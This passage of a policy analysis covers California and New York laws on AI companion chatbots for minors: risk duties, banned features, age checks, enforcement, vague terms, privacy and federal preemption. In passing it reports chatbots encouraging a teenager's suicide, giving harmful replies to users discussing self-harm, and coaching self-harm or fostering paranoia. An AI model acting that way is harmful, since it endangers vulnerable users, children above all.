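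The main duties toward children begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk that it will cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. It must then reduce the risks it finds. By default, a child can use a chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or persistent memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. A child's session in California will therefore normally end two hours before Article 47 would require a reminder in New York.

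Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The duty to alert parents is weaker than some reports suggest. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that an operator will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text lets an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to 988 or a similar helpline. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot conversations.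 The choice is reasonable because some children are in danger from their parents, but it also lets an operator avoid alerting parents before harm occurs.

Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including the makers of many small companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same deadlines and exemption, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

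Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to set time limits for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Article 47 has no rule that counts penalties per child. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and, unlike SB 243, the law guarantees no minimum damages. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that an amendment days before the final vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

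Adam's Law also leaves a six-month gap in protections for minors, which appears accidental. It deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors from section 22602 on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Read literally, California's chatbot laws will not require break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors during those months. The crisis protocol and the notice for users who would otherwise be misled stay in force for all ages.

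OpenAI supported the law, although a year earlier it had favored federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Its lobbyists had also opposed a similar California bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. According to Forlini, OpenAI worked for months with the legislators behind Adam's Law to shape the text, sometimes in heated meetings. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to Newsom that SB 1119 was a strong framework, but that she hoped for opportunities to "improve key provisions". Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI, also called the law "a serious and much needed step forward", which is some evidence that the rules are not weak even though the company helped to write them.

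### Article 48

New York responded with Article 48, which bans features outright. The Assembly passed the bill, S9051B, unanimously in June 2026, and Hochul signed it on 28 October. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at the signing Hochul described a 16-year-old whose chatbot was "actively encouraging him to end his own life". When she proposed Article 47, she had talked mainly about loneliness and unhealthy attachment.

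The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", according to New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Nearly every general-purpose assistant meets that definition. Customer service bots and research or efficiency tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that will also discuss a breakup is covered. The 12 barred features fall into four groups:

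- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- **Building attachment:** flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions; using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails.
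- **Dangerous content:** promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; sexually explicit material.
- **Later additions:** any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it by regulation.

Asking unprompted emotional questions is also one of the three criteria that define an AI companion under Article 47. Any product that meets this older definition therefore has at least one feature that the new law bars for minors. In effect, New York has banned AI companions for everyone under 18, and an operator that wants to serve teenagers must remove at least one of the defining features from its product.

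Operators can still offer these features to adults, but only after checking their age. A user's own statement can establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Until more detailed regulations apply, operators must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information used for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it.

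The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The final law has no private right of action. It does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" Article 47, so the crisis protocol and the non-human notice still apply to both adults and minors.

The start date is uncertain. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027, as does *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report. But *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report on the attorney general's November announcement, says the child chatbot protections begin in June 2027. New York governors sometimes sign a bill after agreeing with legislators to amend it in the next session, which could explain the later date, but this is a guess.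 Operators would be wise to prepare for January.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The vagueness is a serious problem because Article 48 has no general defense for reasonable measures. If an AI tutor tells a 15-year-old "I think you did a great job", it has arguably expressed a personal opinion and may have flattered her. Adam's Law bars only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", which is still vague but would clearly protect the tutor.

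The limit on memory could interfere with suicide prevention. Suppose a teenager mentions on Monday that he has thought about dying and on Thursday says he is giving away his guitar. The second remark is alarming mainly because of the first, which the 12-hour rule, read literally, prevents the chatbot from using. Article 48 has no exception for safety, but California's drafters excluded information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from their definition of persistent memory.

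The Business Council objected most strongly to the age checks. The bill defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet operators must check everyone before offering the barred features, so adults would have to give up sensitive information to use an ordinary assistant. The deletion rule and the alternatives to government ID reduce that risk but don't remove it. The council also noted that SB 243 required no universal age check, but that argument became much weaker when California adopted Adam's Law. The council urged legislators to let Article 47 work first. However, experience with referrals and notices would reveal little about whether flattery or memory harms children, the question Article 48 addresses.

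Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied to the tech and business groups that lawmakers had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. His reply gives a reason to act, but the sponsors' amendments do more to address the complaint about vague terms. They removed a ban on first-person pronouns, which would have made "I found three options for you" an unsafe feature, and they dropped private lawsuits. They also left the attorney general the power to write regulations, which could define flattery and personal opinions and explain how the memory limit applies in a crisis.

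## Enforcement, unclear terms and the dispute over state authority

No lawsuit, settlement, penalty or official guidance naming Article 47 appears to have become public in the 13 months since it took effect. Attorney General Letitia James may have acted on the law privately, because her office can question a company without announcing it, and a company that quietly fixes its product has no reason to disclose the inquiry. Operators that don't comply still risk penalties, which accrue daily. An operator that has had no crisis protocol since November 2025 could already owe up to about $5.9 million.

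### What the attorney general has done

James has taken most of her public action on chatbots jointly with other states. MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) reports that the first joint step after Article 47 took effect came on 10 December 2025, when she announced that she and 41 other attorneys general had written to 13 companies. They included Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Replika and Nomi AI, as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

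The letter demanded safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, and asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Three of the five cases that the office lists from the letter involved adults, which supports New York's choice to protect users of every age. The letter was not legally binding, and most of the signatories could only ask for changes because they had no companion law to enforce. James could already have sued an operator that failed to tell users they were not communicating with a human.

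New York subpoenaed documents from OpenAI on 12 June 2026 as part of a multistate investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that the subpoena covers advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and internal policies. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

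None of these reports identifies Article 47 as the basis for the subpoena, and the article might not cover ChatGPT. But the subpoenaed records of how OpenAI keeps people engaged might show whether the company designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. The law's coverage of general-purpose assistants depends largely on that question.

James came closest to using Article 47 publicly in October 2026, after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Two days after the filing, James and 39 other attorneys general submitted a notice seeking protections for children and for users' data in any sale (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). James's office pointed out that New York already requires companion companies to respond to suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to an AI. *New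 York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports no accusation that Character.AI had violated either requirement.

That restraint is surprising because Character.AI's personas are close to the law's central case, and the attorneys general said their investigations had found harmful responses to users who discussed self-harm. The states had tried to negotiate with the company but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarizes the notice. Only Kentucky had sued. One possible explanation is that some of the conduct may be older than Article 47, since several of the investigations began after a 2024 lawsuit. Another is that a harmful reply does not by itself prove that an operator lacked a reasonable protocol.

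The notice also includes a request that any buyer maintain crisis safeguards. New York law would already require this of a buyer that kept the companions running, because the buyer would become their operator. But Character.AI adopted its ban on open-ended chat for minors voluntarily, and the states warned that a buyer could reverse it.

On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Its main task is to enforce the RAISE Act, New York's law on the largest AI developers, from 1 January 2027. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce the law on detecting suicidal ideation. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy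 threats* says she is still building the team.

Dedicated staff could improve enforcement, because Article 47 does not require operators to report anything and users are unlikely to notice that a crisis protocol is missing. Investigators could check compliance by testing the apps themselves. To check the non-human notice, they would need little more than an account and three hours of conversation. Testing the crisis protocol would take more work, since they would have to send messages that hint at a crisis more or less directly and decide which ones a reasonable detector should have caught.

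### Whether New York needed a special law

Other states have sued chatbot companies without a law like Article 47. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states all claim that OpenAI marketed its products as safe when they were not, in breach of laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it would keep improving them.

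Florida sued OpenAI in June, treating ChatGPT as a defective product. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January, alleging violations of the state's consumer protection and data protection acts, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). These general laws reach further than Article 47. They can cover any chatbot, and they can cover what it says as well as how it responds to a user in danger.

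New York has recently strengthened its general law. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general pursue unfair and abusive conduct as well as deception. It also removes a court-made rule that had limited her to conduct affecting consumers or the public at large. She could therefore sue over a dangerous companion chatbot without relying on Article 47.

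An operator that never promised safety may not have deceived anyone, so without Article 47 the attorney general would have to persuade a court that selling a companion without a crisis protocol was unfair or abusive. Under Article 47, she would only have to show that the protocol was missing. The statute also requires every operator to have a protocol in advance, while a lawsuit directly binds only the company that loses it. OpenAI made a similar point in its own defense when it called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

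The eight suits are less than two months old, and it is not yet clear whether general laws will succeed against chatbots. Still, the suits show that New York did not need Article 47 to take legal action over serious harm. Article 47 has the narrower advantage of requiring a cheap precaution before the harm occurs.

### Unclear terms

Article 47 does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what makes a crisis protocol reasonable beyond a referral to a crisis service. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out both gaps in its Mondaq article for companies preparing to comply.

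The statute covers suicidal ideation "expressed by a user" but does not specify whether words given to a character count. Suppose a user in a role-play writes, in the voice of a defeated knight, that he wants to die. A hotline number is an irritating interruption if he is only telling a story, but it may be exactly what the law is meant to provide if he is using the knight to say something about himself. A simple filter would catch the word "die" but could not distinguish between these cases, and the statute does not specify whether such a filter is good enough.

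Article 47 does not expressly authorize the attorney general to settle these questions by regulation. New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists five sections, none of them on rulemaking, while Article 48 has a section for it. Courts could settle the questions if cases were brought, but without public enforcement the terms remain unclear.

A defender of the law could reply that "reasonable" is an ordinary legal standard, which courts apply to drivers, doctors and many others. A fixed list of warning phrases would be clearer, but it would miss users who only hint, and it would soon be outdated as software changed. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones.

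This is a good answer on the crisis protocol but a weaker one on who must have it. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the definition as covering chatbots that "act as an AI companion", even if they weren't designed to be one. The statute's wording is "designed to simulate", so the maker of a general-purpose assistant could reasonably disagree with the firm. James could reduce the uncertainty by publishing her interpretation with a few examples. It would not bind a court, but it would take little effort, and companies would know when to expect a lawsuit.

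### Privacy, speech and cost

Article 47 raises a privacy concern, though no company or civil liberties group appears to have pressed it publicly. To detect suicidal thoughts, an operator must scan some of its users' most intimate conversations. The scanning alone tells the operator little that it could not already learn, because the software must process every message to reply. The greater danger is a stored record that a particular person may be suicidal. Article 47 neither requires nor limits such records, but an operator that may have to prove its "reasonable efforts" has a reason to keep them.

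The Character.AI bankruptcy shows how such records could pass to a buyer. According to Bot Mutiny, the states warned in their notice that a sale could transfer conversations containing mental health disclosures, and that chat histories can include enough detail about a person's job, home and location to identify them even without a name. Some of the records would also be wrong, because a sensitive detector flags many people who are in no danger. Operators do not need a permanent record to show a user a hotline number, so the legislature could fix most of this by requiring them to delete the flags after showing the referral, much as Article 48 requires them to delete the information from age checks.

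The free-speech objection is that the state is forcing companies to deliver its message. This objection to Article 47 also seems to have no prominent public advocate. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. "You are not communicating with a human" is plainly factual. The scripted statement in A6767, that a computer program cannot feel human emotion, would have been easier to challenge because it makes a claim about machine minds.

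New York has a stronger case for the opening notice than for the repeated ones, and a court could strike down only the repeated ones. If users already know that their companion is not human, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue, the state will struggle to show that a third reminder in one day prevents deception. It could defend the reminder as a health measure that interrupts long sessions, but it has little evidence that the interruption helps. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a notice that California required unlicensed pregnancy centers to give, partly because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical".

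President Donald Trump shares the objection about cost. The Department of Justice staff memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes his complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is hardest on start-ups. A small company does have to pay someone to read each state's law, and a good detector costs money to build or buy.

But Article 47 adds less to the patchwork of state laws than most chatbot laws do, because an operator can use the same non-human notice and crisis protocol nationwide. The patchwork objection is stronger against Article 48 and Adam's Law, whose different rules on memory and age checks may require different versions of a product. Even The Business Council, which opposed Article 48, evidently found Article 47 tolerable.

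### Federal preemption

Trump wants a single national policy instead of differing state laws. The House had passed one form of this earlier in 2025, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, the day after James announced the states' letter to the 13 companies.

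The order does not "preempt, repeal, or invalidate" any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. StateScoop overstates its effect by describing it as "banning states from enforcing" their AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order; Congress must override it, or a court must find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, issue guidance on how existing federal statutes apply to AI, and attach conditions to federal funding. These steps could make some state laws expensive to keep even if the federal government never wins a case.

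The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to bring those challenges. No suit against Article 47 appears to have become public. In November, the department set up a separate task force that coordinates cases about the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The order makes a narrow exception for child safety. According to National Law Review, it tells the officials who draft Trump's proposed legislation not to recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety protections. That instruction concerns what the White House asks of Congress, and Congress is free to ignore it. Article 47, the older law, might not qualify for the exception in any case, because it protects adults as well as children. Article 48 has a much better claim because it is expressly about minors.

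Courts have so far rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbot companies, according to The Next Web. The 1996 federal statute shields websites from liability for what other people post on them.

The larger threat is a new act of Congress, and several proposals are circulating. The White House has a legislative framework that would preempt state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of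 AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Article 47 would probably survive that wording. It regulates companies that operate a companion or provide it to users, and an operator can add a detector and a notice without changing how anyone builds the underlying model. A company could argue that teaching a model to recognize hints of suicidal thinking is part of its development, but the statute does not require that method. A Senate draft reported in September poses a greater risk. It would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its effect on Article 47 would depend on how it defined state AI laws and whether it exempted rules on consumer protection or suicide prevention.

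State officials from both parties have resisted federal preemption. James joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have restricted state safeguards, and in June a group of state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing the Great American AI Act. State officials have also sought federal rules. In September, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). A federal law could meet both demands by setting a national minimum and letting states add to it.

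In mid-November the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft that its sponsors had not formally introduced. Any bill that has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, will have to start again. Article 47 could still be at risk under Democratic control, since Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the House draft, is a Democrat.
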